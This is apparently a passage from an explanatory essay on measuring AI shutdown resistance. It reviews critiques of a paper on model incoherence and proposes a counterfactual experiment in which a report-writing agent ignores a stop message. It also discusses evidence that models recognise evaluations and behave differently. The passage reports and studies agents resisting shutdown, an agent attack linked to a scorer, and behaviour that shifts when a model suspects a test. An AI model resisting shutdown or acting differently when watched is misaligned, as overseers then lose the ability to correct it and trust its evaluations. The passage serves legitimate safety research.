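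Critics think this goes too far. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with tiny errors, nearly all from variance, would count as highly incoherent, but that this label wouldn't be reassuring about what the model was pursuing. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also finds the results on model size mixed at best. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

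*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. Longer chains of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible, so the extra variance might come from the questions rather than the models. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure also combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

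The measure can't distinguish a goal from a habit either. An agent that ignores every message of a certain kind has an error-incoherence of zero, whether it does so to pursue a goal or out of habit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the CoinRun agent failed to collect the moved coin because it had learned the wrong goal, but a habit of moving in one direction would produce the same consistent error.

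Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of their work that matters most for resistance produced as a by-product of training. They believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well, but they worry that if an objective is badly chosen, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. A reward that favours working around obstacles is such an objective. The attack on Hugging Face also looks more like consistent error than random error, since nearly all the agents studied gave reasons involving the scorer. However, those agents were exchanging messages, so their reasons weren't independent.

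### From the dog at the door to the agent

*Counterfactual testing* means changing what an action will achieve to see whether the behaviour changes. The owner of the dog that whines at the door could get up as usual on some evenings, and stay seated and look unconvinced on others. If the dog whined just as much on both kinds of evening, that would suggest the whining is a habit.

If the dog does stop, the result is less clear. It may understand that its owner doubts it, or it may only have learned that a seated owner never opens the door. To tell which, the experimenter would need a sign of scepticism that the dog has never seen before.

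The matching test for the report-writing agent varies whether ignoring a stop message prevents the shutdown, while keeping the task and the wording the same:

1. Give the agent the same half-finished report and the same stop message in every run. Record whether it opens the next file instead of running the shutdown script.
2. Put a manual in its folder that describes two modes. In one, the shutdown happens only if the agent runs the script. In the other, the system shuts the agent down after its next action, whatever that action is. A settings file gives the current mode as A or B.
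3. Swap the meanings of A and B in half the runs. Every sentence then appears equally often in both conditions, and only the combination of manual and setting reveals whether the agent can prevent the shutdown.
4. Show the same files to separate copies of the model and ask whether opening the next file would prevent the shutdown. If they often get this wrong, simplify the manual, because an agent that misunderstands the difference can't respond to it.
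5. Assign 500 runs to each condition at random and compare the rates.

Two further conditions reuse the earlier ways of telling the three agents apart. The agent can prevent the shutdown in both, but in one it is told that another system will finish the report, and in the other the stop message uses unfamiliar words.

| Cause of resistance | Agent can prevent the shutdown | Shutdown comes anyway | Another system will finish the report | Message in unfamiliar words |
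|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | High | High | High | Low |
| Unfinished task | High | Low | Low | High |
| Hostility to the overseer | High | Low | High | High |
| Random lapses | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the agent ignores the message in 40% of runs when it can prevent the shutdown and in 10% when it can't. With 500 runs in each condition, the difference is 30 percentage points, give or take 5. So in a substantial share of runs, the agent's choice depended on whether it could prevent the shutdown. The 10% could come from habit, lapses or confusion about the manual, and the other two conditions would help to tell these apart.

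### When the agent suspects a test

The comparison fails if the agent identifies the situation as a test and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

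A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. If an agent obeyed whenever it suspected a test, a true difference of 30 points would shrink to about 22 at the higher of these rates. If it suspected a test 99% of the time, the difference would be 0.3 points, far too small for 500 runs to detect. The experimenter would see the agent stop nearly every time and might conclude that it had neither a habit of resisting nor a plan to resist.

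Suspicion can also increase resistance, as it may have done when Gemini interpreted its shutdown notice as part of a puzzle. It is especially troublesome if it differs between conditions, because the comparison would then partly measure suspicion. For example, a system that shuts an agent down whatever it does may seem more artificial than one that waits for a script.

Building tests from real work should help keep models from recognizing them as tests. Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness, and in simulated deployments all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real conversations. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools, using the original transcript, the code and records of past tool responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, close to chance. An experimenter could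 take a real session in which a user interrupted an agent, replay it up to the interruption and change only whether the agent could avoid being interrupted.

The agent might still treat the situation as fiction. Smith and colleagues found that models role-playing in the MASK honesty test almost always stopped when told they could. An experimenter could end each run with a similar message and ask the agent whether the shutdown had seemed real. The answer would be only rough evidence, because the question itself may make the agent doubt that it was.

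An overseer can act on the results of such experiments without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Some researchers would object that no such experiment can reveal this, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If resistance falls when the agent can't prevent the shutdown or when its work is safe, saving unfinished work before every shutdown should reduce it. If neither change makes a difference but rewording the message does, the overseer should look for the cue in the wording and retrain the agent on as many variations of it as possible.
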